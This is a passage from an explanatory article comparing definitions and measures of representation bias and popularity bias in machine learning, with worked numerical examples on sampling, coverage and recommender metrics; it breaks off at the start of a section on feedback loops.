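# Representation bias, popularity bias and demographic bias in machine learning: what each means and how they overlap

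## What "bias" means and what a classification of biases needs

In machine learning, *bias* refers to many different faults and to a few things that are not faults. Researchers often list representation bias (too little data about part of a population), popularity bias (favouring what is already popular) and demographic bias (differences between groups of people) together, as three kinds of the same thing. Whether they belong together depends on what each term refers to and what the list is for.

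### How a machine-learning system comes about

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A bank that wants help with loan applications, for instance, might collect records of earlier applicants. Each record has some *features*, such as income, debts and occupation, and a *label*, the answer the software should give, which here is whether the person repaid the loan. These records are the *training data*. A program searches for a mathematical function that turns the features into something close to the labels, and the resulting function is the *model*. The model uses a new applicant's features to predict whether they will repay.

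Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write the search as a minimisation. If record number i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ, the program looks for the function f that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

L(f) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

A learning algorithm cannot search all functions, because infinitely many fit any finite set of records perfectly, and most do so by memorising the records, which doesn't help with new cases. So the designer has to restrict the search, for instance to straight-line relations. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference for some functions over others *bias*, and people now usually call it *inductive bias*. A model with too little inductive bias fits the noise in the records, while one with too much fits neither the old records nor new ones.

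Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, use a loan example to distinguish three populations that are easy to confuse. The *target population* is the people or things the data should represent, such as residents of the state, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. A team can rarely record all of them, so it works with a *development sample*, which it then splits. Of 1,000 records, 600 might be used for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test. The *use population* is the people or things the finished system is applied to, and it may not resemble the other two. If a bank trains a system on past borrowers and then offers the service to students who have never borrowed, the use population includes people outside the target population.

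A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items, such as films, products or people, to show a user. Its training data are mostly records of which users watched, bought or rated which items. These data therefore cover two populations, users and items, and can contain little about either.

### Bias as departure from a standard

A coin that lands heads 70% of the time is biased because it departs from the even split people expect of coins, even though it harms nobody. Every claim of bias relies on a standard like this, whether or not the speaker states it.

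The philosophers Danks and London define bias simply as deviation from a standard. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that this definition is too broad. A burglary departs from the standard of lawful behaviour, and an athlete who fails a tryout falls short of a standard of performance, but neither is a case of bias. They follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who ties bias to standards of symmetry, which require certain things to match or come out alike. Waters and Honenberger therefore define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Bias in this sense is not necessarily bad, since a data set about an uneven world has to be uneven to be accurate. They advise anyone who calls a system biased to specify which symmetry it breaks and whether breaking it is bad in that setting.

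Image search shows why the advice is useful. In 2018 women ran about 5% of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest US companies by revenue. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag ask whether image results for "CEO" should reflect that number. If 5 of the first 100 pictures show women, the page is accurate for the Fortune 500 but has 45 fewer women than an equal split would. A page with 50 women would show an equal split but overstate women's share of these jobs tenfold.

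A model can produce unwanted results even when its data are sampled and measured perfectly, because the data reflect the world as it is or was. Suresh and Guttag call this *historical bias*. Better data cannot settle whether such results are acceptable, and they leave the choice of standard to the people with a stake in the result, including those it portrays. By the time they wrote, Google had changed its search results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women.

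Even the factual standard requires choosing a *reference distribution*, the shares against which someone compares a result. For chief executives, these shares vary with the year and the list. Fortune (2024) counted 52 women at the head of Fortune 500 companies, or 10.4%. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) counted 55, or 11%. On the Global 500, which ranks companies worldwide, Fortune (2026) counted 34, or 6.8%. A page with 10 women in 100 would have shown about twice the Fortune 500 share in 2018. Today it would be slightly below the Fortune 500 share and well above the Global 500 share. Neither list represents chief executives in general, most of whom run companies far too small to be included.

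### Error, inequality and process

Waters and Honenberger sort most of what people call AI bias by the kind of symmetry it breaks. The page with 5 women breaks one kind but keeps another.

An *error bias* is a mismatch between a model and the thing it represents, as with a skewed sample. An *inequality bias* is a difference in the treatment of individuals or data points from different groups. Phrases such as "racial bias" and "gender bias" almost always refer to this kind. A *process bias* is a departure from an ideal way of proceeding, such as valid deduction or the rules of probability. The mental shortcuts that psychologists call cognitive biases are process biases. Compared with the 2018 Fortune 500, the page with 5 women has no error bias but a large inequality bias. Inequality in this sense need not be unfair. A hospital should give more care to patients at greater risk, even though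 this means treating patients unequally.

One case can be a bias in two senses at once. Waters and Honenberger imagine a model of consumer preferences whose training data misrepresent how women behave. The mismatch between the sample and women at large is an error bias. The model then predicts less accurately for one sex than for the other, which is an inequality bias. In another of their examples, a food charity has promised to rank applications by need and then by distance, but puts all applications from certain places at the bottom. It breaks its own procedure and treats applicants unequally. Waters and Honenberger still distinguish the senses, because a person has to know which symmetry failed before judging whether the failure matters and what to repair.

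Waters and Honenberger also raise a doubt about their own scheme. They argue that people call random errors noise or variance, and speak naturally of bias only when errors fall differently on different parts of what the model represents. This suggests that inequality underlies the other two senses. The argument is weakest for constant errors. Statisticians would call a scale biased if it added a kilogram to every reading. To bring this case under inequality, Waters and Honenberger have to point out that a fixed addition is proportionally larger for small values. That is true, but people would rarely complain about the scale for that reason.

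### How AI researchers use the word

In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) tried to map the varied uses of "bias" by computer. They gathered 16,464 papers with the word in the title, abstract or keywords. After they removed duplicates and kept only papers in English from after 2000, 14,355 remained, of which 6,520 also matched a list of AI terms. They ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the abstracts of those 6,520 papers. It produced 39 topics, but only 24 reappeared in each of three runs, and human coders removed six of those as incoherent or irrelevant. The researchers grouped the remaining 18 under four themes: algorithmic bias, bias specific to an application, data bias, and social and ethical bias.

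The meaning of "bias" differs a great deal from topic to topic. In work on training neural networks, a bias is one of the model's adjustable numbers, which researchers tune. Designers of search algorithms deliberately bias the search towards promising regions. In computer vision, some researchers build in the human bias towards looking at the centre of a picture, because this improves predictions of what people will look at. In magnetic resonance imaging, the "bias field" is a smooth distortion that spoils the scan. In papers on fairness, bias means discrimination by attributes such as gender or race. Popularity bias appears in the topic on user behaviour, which the researchers class as social and ethical bias.

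Jarrahi and colleagues identify two broad conceptions of bias. In the *technical* conception, bias is a persistent divergence from accuracy, which better statistics can reduce. In the *sociotechnical* conception, it is a departure from equal or fair outcomes for social groups, and it arises from institutions and data together with the software. They conclude that the field has no shared meaning for the term, and that many technical papers treat bias as a property of the algorithm or the data alone, ignoring where people use the system.

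The conclusion is fair, but the method probably exaggerates the disagreement. A search for the word "bias" finds unrelated uses of the word as well as rival views. A neural-network researcher who tunes a bias parameter, for example, does not disagree with a fairness researcher about discrimination. Topic models also group words rather than definitions, and Jarrahi and colleagues concede that some topics may reflect patterns in the literature other than views about bias. The disagreement that matters for a classification is the narrower one between people who apply different standards to the same system and output, as with the pictures of chief executives.

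### Sorting by one question at a time

Because "bias" has so many meanings, researchers draw up lists of biases. As in any classification, the categories can overlap or leave cases out. If a librarian sorts books into "French", "long" and "about gardening", a 600-page gardening manual in French belongs in all three categories, and a 90-page English novel belongs in none.

The librarian has mixed questions of language, length and subject. The question by which a classification sorts its cases is its *principle of division*, and the old rule is to use one at a time. Frické, in *Logical division*, takes the standard rules from a 1918 logic textbook: the classes must not overlap, together they must cover every case, and each division must have a single basis. The textbook's example of a bad division sorts men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists, so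 a French artist belongs to two classes. A real example of a bad division is in the London Education Classification, which divided learners into teenager, adult, older person, parent and housewife.

Using a single basis for classification helps ensure that the classes exclude one another. Frické points out that if no living artist happened to be French, the mixed list would work, but only until a French artist appeared. With nationality alone, we know in advance that the classes cannot overlap (leaving aside dual citizens). Since a lack of overlap can be luck, a few examples that each fit under only one heading are poor evidence that the headings exclude one another.

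Completeness is easier to achieve. A class for "everything else" gives the short English novel a place, though readers learn only that the other labels do not fit it. Adding this class does not solve the problem of the French gardening manual, which fits more than one label.

What does help is to keep all three questions and ask them separately. Hudon, in *Facet*, traces the library term to the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan and warns that writers use it loosely. In one of the clearer definitions that Hudon collects, a *facet* is the whole set of subclasses that results from dividing a class by a single characteristic, as when age divides people into children, adolescents and adults. A faceted classification has several such questions, independent of one another, and puts each of them to every case. For the books it looks like this:

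| Book | Place in the mixed list | Language | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600-page gardening manual in French | all three classes | French | long | gardening |
| 90-page novel in English | no class | English | short | fiction |
| 600-page history in English | "long" | English | long | history |

Each book now has exactly one answer in each column. The labels "French" and "long" no longer compete, because they answer different questions.

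Hjørland, in *Classification*, treats a single criterion, exclusive classes and complete coverage as requirements of particular theories of classification, not of classification in general. Frické adds that the method failed for living species, whose members often share no single defining property, and that it works best for classes that people devise for a purpose, such as income bands or file types. Classes of bias are closer to income bands than to species, so whoever draws them up can choose which questions to classify them by. How strict the classification should be depends on its use. Overlapping headings do little harm in a developer's checklist, but they will lead a researcher who counts the reported failures of each kind to count some of them twice.

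Waters and Honenberger classify biases in this way. Their grid crosses the type of broken symmetry with the stage at which the bias appears, from the choice of model through data, training and outputs to application. Some cells hold only an X because the combination makes little sense. For example, they see no error bias in the choice of a model. Empty cells are not a defect in a faceted scheme. Frické's example is a jeweller who classifies rings by price and gemstone, and who may well have no cheap diamonds.

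## Representation bias, or too little data about part of a population

A model trained on few examples of a kind of person or thing usually learns about it badly. This problem is commonly called *representation bias*. Researchers agree on the typical case, in which a group barely appears in the data and then gets poor predictions, but they disagree on whether the term applies only when the sampling is at fault.

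### Where the shortage comes from

Several later surveys take the term from Suresh and Guttag. By their 2021 definition, a system has representation bias if its development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then "fails to generalize well for a subset of the use population", meaning that it works less well on new cases from that subset. Under-representation that does not worsen results therefore does not meet the definition.

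Suresh and Guttag describe three ways representation bias can arise. One is that the target population differs from the population the model is used on. Even if a team samples Boston flawlessly, its data may represent Indianapolis poorly, and if the data are 30 years old, they may also represent today's Boston poorly.

Representation bias can also come from uneven sampling, which statisticians call *sampling bias*. A team may want a model of an infectious disease for all adults but have medical records only for patients who seemed ill enough to need further screening. In the 2019 version of the paper, Suresh and Guttag also mention data from smartphone apps, which under-represent older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures meant to represent natural images in general. About 45% of the pictures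 come from the United States and most of the rest from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe, while China accounts for 1% and India 2.1%. In 2017 Shankar and colleagues found that a model trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising some categories, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) cites an investigation of US clinical models in which 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients.

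Representation bias can also arise when the sample perfectly represents the target population and people use the model on that same population. Suppose the target population for a medical data set is adults aged 18 to 40, and 5% of them are pregnant. Suresh and Guttag expect the model to be less reliable for pregnant people, because it has less data about them to learn from.

"Under-represents" is an odd word for this case. If 5% of the population and 5% of the sample are pregnant, the sample represents pregnant people in exact proportion but includes too few of them. The 2019 version is clearer. If the distribution of the training data, P̂, differs from the true distribution, P, the data have *selection bias* in the statistician's sense. Representation bias arises when P̂ yields too few examples from some part of the range of possible cases, which can happen even when P̂ and P are identical.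 That part can be a kind of person or a kind of label, such as a rare diagnosis.

### One definition under two names

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines representation bias more narrowly. In its glossary, the bias "arises due to non-random sampling of subgroups", so that trends estimated for one population do not carry over to data from a new one. Under this definition, a random sample of adults has no representation bias, even if the model works badly for the 5% who are pregnant. A random sample of Boston's population also has none, even if a team uses it in Indianapolis.

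The glossary credits this entry to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), but the survey defines representation bias differently. Its definition follows Suresh and Guttag and refers to how people "define and sample from a population", so it can also cover a badly chosen target population. NIST's wording nearly matches the survey's entry for *sampling bias*, which also begins with non-random sampling of subgroups and ends with trends that fail to carry over. It is unclear whether the change of name was deliberate.

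Another survey, *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), defines representation bias as a mismatch between the distribution of the training samples and the true distribution. Like NIST's definition, this one excludes the case of the pregnant 5%.

The two definitions also disagree in the other direction, since a dataset can have sampling bias and still have plenty of data about every group. Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate sampling bias with an imagined study of pasta and body mass index among athletes, people with normal activity levels and people who do not exercise. Within each group, those who eat more pasta have a lower index. The trend is reversed in the pooled data because the groups differ from one another. If a second study samples one group more often than the rest, this sampling bias makes the pooled trend almost disappear, while the trends within the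 groups stay the same.

If the model works badly for someone in each case, the two definitions sort the cases as follows:

| Case | Suresh and Guttag | NIST glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of Boston, model used in Indianapolis | representation bias | no |
| Random sample of adults, 5% of them pregnant | representation bias | no |
| Records only of patients ill enough for screening | representation bias | representation bias |
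| One fitness group sampled more often, ample data on all | no | representation bias |

Deliberate oversampling is another reason NIST's definition seems odd. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a US survey that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24. Researchers who used it to predict suicide attempts then weighted the records so that the totals matched the population. Statisticians would still call such a survey random, since everyone has a known chance of selection. But it samples some subgroups more often than others, as in the second pasta study, to avoid having too few records of small groups. A definition that depends only on uneven sampling therefore comes close to treating a way of preventing representation bias as an example of it.

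Chasalow and Levy noted the ambiguity in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), a year before NIST's glossary appeared. They point out that "representation bias" can mean a disproportionate sample, or that a model serves small groups badly even when the sample is proportionate. Suresh and Guttag's definition is more useful because uneven sampling already has a name. If "representation bias" were used for uneven sampling instead, the problem affecting the pregnant 5% would have no name.

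### Share and count

A small example separates two quantities that the phrase "too little data" runs together. Suppose that 95% of a population belongs to a majority and 5% to a minority, and that a team draws 1,000 people at random. It gets about 950 members of the majority and 50 of the minority. The team wants to know the average of some blood measurement in each group, and the measurement varies equally in both, with a standard deviation σ of 10 points. The typical error of an estimated average, its *standard error*, depends on the number of people n:

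standard error = σ / √n

The error is 10/√950, or about 0.32 points, for the majority and 10/√50, or about 1.41 points, for the minority. The minority's error is about 4.4 times as large (√(950/50) = √19).

Now the team draws 10,000 people instead, about 9,500 from the majority and 500 from the minority. Both errors fall by a factor of √10, about 3.2, to 0.10 and 0.45 points, so their ratio is still 4.4. Each error depends on how many people are sampled from that group, while the ratio depends only on the groups' shares. To estimate the minority's average as precisely as it first estimated the majority's, the team would need 950 minority members, which means a random sample of 19,000.

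Only the count matters here because the team estimates each average separately. A model that uses the same adjustable numbers for both groups behaves differently. In the extreme case, the model can predict only one number for everybody. Suppose the true averages are 100 for the majority and 120 for the minority. The single number that minimises the total squared error is the overall average, 101, which is off by 1 point for the majority and by 19 for the minority. A sample ten times as large, with the same share of each group, gives the same answer. Suresh and Guttag call the use of one model for groups that need different ones *aggregation bias*. They add that, together with representation bias, it can produce a model that fits the dominant population. Most real models fall between separate estimates and a single shared number, so both share and count can matter.

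Weighting increases the minority's share of the total weight but doesn't add people to the data. If the team counts each of the 50 minority records 19 times, the minority has half the total weight and the best single number moves to 110, but the team still has data on only 50 people from the minority. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about election polls, where heavier weights in effect copy the same few respondents and do not capture the range of opinion in a small group.

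Small counts also make the failure hard to see. If the team sets aside 300 of its 1,000 records for the final test, about 15 of them describe minority members. If the model is right for 90% of people in both groups, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points for the majority and about 7.7 for the minority. One mistake among the 15 moves the minority's score by almost 7 points. A pooled score hides the problem because the majority makes up 95% of the test. Suresh and Guttag identify a separate fault, *evaluation bias*, which occurs when the benchmark used to compare models does not represent the use population. Two common benchmarks for facial analysis, Adience and IJB-A, contained only 7.4% and 4.4% dark-skinned women, so tests on them did not reveal how badly commercial systems did on those faces. Buolamwini and Gebru reported the systems' poor performance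 in 2018.

### Measuring under-representation

Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, review two measures, and they line up with share and count.

The *representation rate* compares groups with one another. If group i has nᵢ records and group j has nⱼ, a data set has a representation rate of τ when

nᵢ / nⱼ ≥ τ

for every pair of groups. A rate of 1 means that all groups are equally large. With 1,000 records of men and women and a required rate of 0.8, the smaller group must have at least 445. Some researchers use a version that gives each group its own score, its count divided by that of the largest group. In an example from *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024), the data contain 100 applicants with a high-school degree and two other groups of 300 and 200. The scores are 0.33, 1.0 and 0.67.

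The *coverage* of a case is the number of similar records in the data set, regardless of how many records other groups have. The data cover the case if this number exceeds a threshold k. With a threshold of 100, the same data set needs about 100 women, whatever the number of men. Someone who knows the application has to choose the threshold. Shahbazi and colleagues mention rules of thumb of about 30 records per group or 20 to 50 per minority subpopulation. Both come from statistics, where 30 is roughly the number at which averages start to behave predictably. They don't guarantee enough data for a model that has to learn how dozens of features work together in a group.

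The two measures come apart in the 95/5 population:

| | Random sample of 1,000 | Random sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority members | 50 | 500 |
| Minority's standard error | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Minority's error relative to majority's | 4.4 times | 4.4 times |
| Representation rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Covered at a threshold of 30 | yes | yes |
| Covered at a threshold of 100 | no | yes |

Shahbazi and colleagues say that the representation rate gives the stronger guarantee but is harder to achieve. In a skewed population, a high rate is also incompatible with proportional sampling, as the unchanged 0.05 illustrates. But the guarantee is stronger only for a given size of data set, since a set of 20 men and 20 women has a perfect representation rate and still has too few of both.

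Both measures become harder to satisfy as the groups become finer. Shahbazi and colleagues note that a sample can be even by age overall but uneven by age among pregnant people, with proportionately fewer of them over 40. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided people by three age bands, two sexes and nine races, which makes 54 cells. Spread evenly, 1,000 records would put only 18 or 19 in each cell, below even the most lenient rule of thumb. Some combinations, such as pregnant men, should be empty, and a person has to tell the software to exclude them.

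Neither measure depends on what the model does with the data. Shahbazi and colleagues define representation bias much as Suresh and Guttag do, with a failure to generalise as part of the definition, but they set out to study it as a property of the data set, independent of its later use. An experiment they adapt from Asudeh and colleagues shows the difference between a gap in the data and a failure to generalise. The researchers trained models to classify points in a picture as inside or outside the outline of a cat, using randomly chosen points labelled with the right answer. They then removed the training points from one patch of the picture. When the patch contained an ear, the models connected the outline across the gap and left out the ear. They misclassified up to 54% of the cat's points in that patch as outside the cat, compared with less than 5% for the picture as a whole. When the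 patch was far from the outline, the models did almost as well there as elsewhere, with a difference of around 4%.

Any measure that only counts records would treat the two patches alike. Under Suresh and Guttag's definition, only the missing ear is a clear case of representation bias, because the model fails only there. A low count can therefore be a sign of representation bias, but confirming it requires testing the model on the part with few records, which takes data about that part.

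### Too few compared with what?

The measures do not determine which reference distribution is right. The three in use are the groups' shares of the population, equal shares, and the number of records the task requires.

Proportional shares are right for describing a population. A pollster who wants a national average needs a miniature of the nation, or weights that turn the sample into one. People who build data sets for machine learning more often want variety. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined the 108 papers that introduced new data sets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. In 66 of them they found the idea that a representative data set covers the diversity of the population, and in only 15 the idea that it is a miniature. Among 32 papers from a computer-vision conference of the same year, the numbers were 27 and 10. (A paper could use both.)

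They also tested the two ideas against each other. They took the records of 195,665 working people in California from a US Census Bureau survey and fitted linear regressions, which add up a weighted contribution from each feature, to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine features such as age, education and race. In each of five rounds they kept a fifth of the records for testing, then trained one model on all the rest and others on samples a fifth as large. One sample was a miniature, with people from each of the 54 cells in proportion. Another, a *density sample*, gave unusual people, whose records had few close neighbours, a higher chance of selection. A third used a *determinantal point process*, a method that favours sets of records that differ from one another. They measured the overall error and how much the distribution of predicted incomes depended on whether a person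 was White (62.2% of the records) or Native American (0.9%), where 0 means not at all.

| Training data | Records | Mean squared error | Gap in predicted incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training records | 156,532 | 0.7912 | 0.2286 |
| Miniature | 31,306 | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
| Density sample | 31,306 | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |
| Determinantal sample | 31,306 | 0.7989 | 0.2144 |

Five times as many records in the same proportions made almost no difference. Compared with the miniature, the density sample, which had different proportions, raised the overall error by about 5% and cut the gap by about a third. One would expect this from a simple model that uses most of the same parameters for every group, like the model that predicted 101 for everybody.

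The result is weaker evidence about representation bias than it looks, because the gap compares predictions for two groups and does not measure how accurate they are for Native Americans. If incomes really differ between the groups, a model can narrow the gap by making wrong predictions. A second measure, which takes people's actual incomes into account, also fell, from 0.0017 for the miniature to 0.0010 for the density sample, but it is not an error rate for Native Americans either. The experiment does show that the sample with the lowest overall error need not have the smallest differences between groups.

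Equal shares are the natural choice for someone who wants to compare how well a system works for different groups. Chasalow and Levy cite Raji and Buolamwini, who call a data set "user-representative" if it contains every subgroup of the users in equal numbers, whatever their shares. Bergman and colleagues raise two objections to this. One concerns whom to count. The user of a facial recognition system may be a police officer, and the user of a system that reads X-rays is a doctor, but the people whom errors harm are those in the pictures. (The use population, despite its name, may not include a system's users.)

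The other objection is that equal numbers of records may not contain equal amounts of information. Bergman and colleagues imagine a system that detects hate speech in Portuguese anywhere in the world. A random sample of Portuguese text from social media would be overwhelmingly Brazilian and would contain little from Angola or Mozambique. Usage also differs between countries, so "bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. Suppose experts found ten times as many distinct hateful words and phrases in Portugal as in Brazil. A good test might then need ten times as many examples from Portugal, so equal shares would be wrong, and shares proportional to population would be worse because Portugal has far fewer people.

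This third standard, enough data for the task, is the one that fits Suresh and Guttag's definition. Under the proportional standard the pregnant 5% are already adequately represented, while under the equal standard they must make up half the sample, even if a few hundred records would be enough. However, the data alone can't show whether a group has enough records. That depends on the model, how much the group differs from the others, and how much error is acceptable, so two people can agree on the counts in a data set and still disagree about whether it has representation bias. More records may also not close a gap between groups, because some gaps have other causes.

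### Other things called representation

A sample can be *representative* and still have representation bias. Chasalow and Levy find that the word has meant a typical example, a miniature, a sample with accurate weights, or one that includes everybody. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied it to the method of sampling and estimation, so a representative method can produce a sample with quite unequal shares. Many readers took *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a portrait of America. The Lynds wanted a city that was as representative as possible, by which they meant something like typical. They chose one with a small Black population and left Black schoolchildren's answers out of at least one of their tables. In machine learning, a "representative set" may be only a summary of a larger data set that doesn't itself represent any particular group of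 people. Chasalow and Levy conclude that writers should usually specify in what respect, and of whom, the data are representative.

In computer science, a *representation* is also the form in which a model encodes its input. Language software, for instance, turns each word into a list of numbers, called a *word embedding*, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. These encodings can be skewed even when there is no shortage of data about anyone. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Garg and colleagues in which embeddings linked occupations such as "nurse" and "engineer" to women or men, and those built from one decade's texts reflected that decade's prejudices. Suresh and Guttag class this skew as historical bias, since an accurate record of a prejudiced world is enough to produce it. De-Arteaga and colleagues used "representation" in this sense when they put "semantic representation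 bias" in the title of a 2019 paper.

Representation bias is easily confused with *representational harm*, which occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a social group in what it shows or says. Representational harm is usually contrasted with *allocative harm*, which occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources. In the 2019 version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for an African American name. If the advertisements lead lenders to turn applicants down, the harm is allocative. Even if the advertisements have no such effect, they spread a stereotype, which is a representational harm.

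Representation bias is a problem in the data and the model, while representational harm is done to people, and either can occur without the other. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a collection of animal pictures in which some families are common and others rare, as they are in the wild. A model trained on it may well do worse on the rare families, and if so it has representation bias, but that doesn't demean any group of people. The embeddings that tie "nurse" to women can reinforce a stereotype even though texts about women are plentiful.

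Bergman and colleagues confuse representation bias with representational harm. Their definition of *representational harms* repeats, almost word for word, Suresh and Guttag's definition of representation bias, in which the development sample under-represents part of the population. They then use "representational biases" for systems that show some groups in a less favourable light, demean them or fail to recognise that they exist, which most researchers call representational harm. A few lines later they describe representational harms as an outcome of models, often due to unrepresentative data, which is closer to the usual meaning.

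The swap affects which cases they group together. They list three findings of representational harm: facial analysis performs poorly on darker-skinned people, object recognition fails on household items from poorer countries, and ImageNet contained racial slurs as labels for pictures of people. The first two are cases of representation bias, and adding pictures of darker-skinned people and of items from poorer countries is at least a sensible thing to try. The slurs have to be deleted, because adding pictures would not remove them.

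## Popularity bias, or favouring what is already popular

A recommender system that learns from past clicks, purchases or ratings usually has plenty of data about a few items and very little about each of the others, which make up the *long tail*. If the system favours items that already have many interactions, researchers call this *popularity bias*. They agree on little else about the concept, including where the bias is and how strongly a system must favour popular items to count as biased. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) call it "contested" in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*.

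### The competing definitions

Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers and found no agreed definition of popularity bias. Some researchers apply the term to the training data, so a data set can have popularity bias before anyone has built a system with it. Zhao and colleagues (2022), for example, wrote of "severe popularity bias" in data where interactions are spread very unevenly over items.

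Most researchers apply the term to what the system recommends. Some use it for any strong emphasis on popular items. Boratto and colleagues add the condition that the system suggests popular items more than niche ones "even when the latter would be of interest". Abdollahpouri and Mansoury use a stricter definition, in which the system recommends popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant".

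Some researchers look for the source of popularity bias in how recommenders are tested. Researchers often score a recommender by its *precision*, the share of recommended items that users turn out to want. Because they average precision over all users, a system can score well by serving the majority and neglecting everyone else.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues define popularity bias as a system focusing so much on popular items that its recommendations "limit the value of the system or create harm" for someone involved, such as users, sellers or the platform.

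### One popular film and four others

Suppose a catalogue has five films, one with 60 past viewings and four with 10 each. The system has 100 recommendation slots. It gives some of them to the popular film and divides the rest equally among the others.

To compare the slots with past viewing, count each viewing at the popularity of its film. The average popularity of what people watched is then

(60 × 60 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 40

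The same sum for the slots gives the *average recommendation popularity*. The relative difference between the two is the *popularity lift*:

lift = (average popularity recommended − average popularity consumed) / average popularity consumed

| Slots for the popular film | Slots for each other film | Average popularity of the slots | Popularity lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 50 | +25% |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 0% |
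| 20 | 20 | 20 | −50% |

If popularity bias is a skew in the training data, all three cases have it, even the one where the system treats the five films equally, because the 100 past viewings are the same in each.

If popularity bias is an emphasis on popular items, the cases with 80 and 60 slots have it and the case with 20 doesn't. Boratto and colleagues add a condition that also depends on who gets the slots. A system with 60 slots for the popular film might show it to exactly the 60 people who want it, so nobody misses a niche film they would have liked.

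If bias means recommending popular items more than their popularity warrants, only the case with 80 slots is biased, assuming a film warrants the same share of slots as it had of viewings. "Warrants" can be read in other ways. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that when a system shows everyone the bestsellers, it is hard to say whether it recommends them more than their popularity warrants. Giving all 100 slots to the popular film produces a lift of +50%, yet that film is the best guess for a viewer the system knows nothing about.

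The accuracy problem needs one more assumption. Let 100 new viewers want films in the old proportions, 60 for the popular film and 10 for each of the others, and let the system hand out its slots without knowing who wants what. With 80 slots for the popular film, the expected share of hits is

0.8 × 0.6 + 4 × (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.50

With 60 slots the score is 40%, and with 20 slots it is 20%. A system that shows everyone the popular film gets the best possible score, 60%, but fails 40 people completely. These percentages match the average popularities in the table (50, 40 and 20) because both calculations weight a film's slots by its viewings. Without personalisation, then, a test on such data rewards only popularity. This bias is in the scoring, whichever list the system produces. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) measures the problem in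 real tests by ranking recommenders by accuracy and by average recommendation popularity, then checking how closely the two rankings agree.

The slot counts don't show whether the recommendations harm anyone. In 2014 Cremonesi and colleagues had 382 people use a simulated hotel-booking site. When every hotel was available, recommending the most popular ones produced the highest average satisfaction. When the popular hotels were booked up, as in high season, a mixed method did better. A list of popular hotels that would pass the harm-based test when every hotel is available might therefore fail it in high season.

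| Definition of popularity bias | 80 slots | 60 slots | 20 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew in the training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Emphasis on popular items | yes | yes | no |
| More than popularity warrants | yes | no | no |
| Artefact of accuracy scores | in the test, which gives 50% | in the test, which gives 40% | in the test, which gives 20% |
| Limits value or causes harm | depends on the effects | depends on the effects | no |

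### What the measures leave out

Schirmer and colleagues sort the common measures into three groups. The first, which includes average recommendation popularity, measures how popular the recommended items are overall. The second measures how concentrated the recommendations are on a few items. The third, which includes popularity lift and related measures, compares each user's recommendations with that user's own history.

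The usual measure of concentration is the *Gini index*, which is 0 when every item gets the same number of slots and approaches 1 when one item in a large catalogue gets them all. In the example it is 0.6 when the popular film gets 80 slots, 0.4 when it gets 60 and 0 when it gets 20. Concentration is popularity bias only if the favoured items were already popular, and the Gini index does not measure that. It would also be 0.6 if the system gave 80 slots to one of the obscure films and 5 to each of the others, although the lift would be about −69%.

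A lift of 0% can also hide large changes for different groups of users. Suppose 60 people have watched only the popular film, 40 have each watched one of four obscure films (10 people per film), and everyone is now recommended the same mix, with 60% of recommendations going to the popular film and 10% to each obscure one. The pooled lift is 0%, but the average popularity rises from 10 to 40 for fans of obscure films, a lift of +300%, and falls by a third for fans of the popular film. For this reason, *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) calculates the lift separately for groups of users. Schirmer and colleagues object that even a single user's average can mislead, because someone who likes both blockbusters and very obscure films could receive only moderately popular ones and show no lift. They instead compare the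 whole spread of popularity in a user's history with the spread in the recommendations.

Measures that divide a catalogue into popular and unpopular items need a cut-off. According to Klimashevskaia and colleagues, researchers usually choose it by rule of thumb. Many count the top 20% of items as popular, but some use 10% or even 1%, so their results are hard to compare.

### The feedback loop

A system can make popular items more popular because its recommendations affect the data from which it next learns. This *feedback loop* runs as follows:

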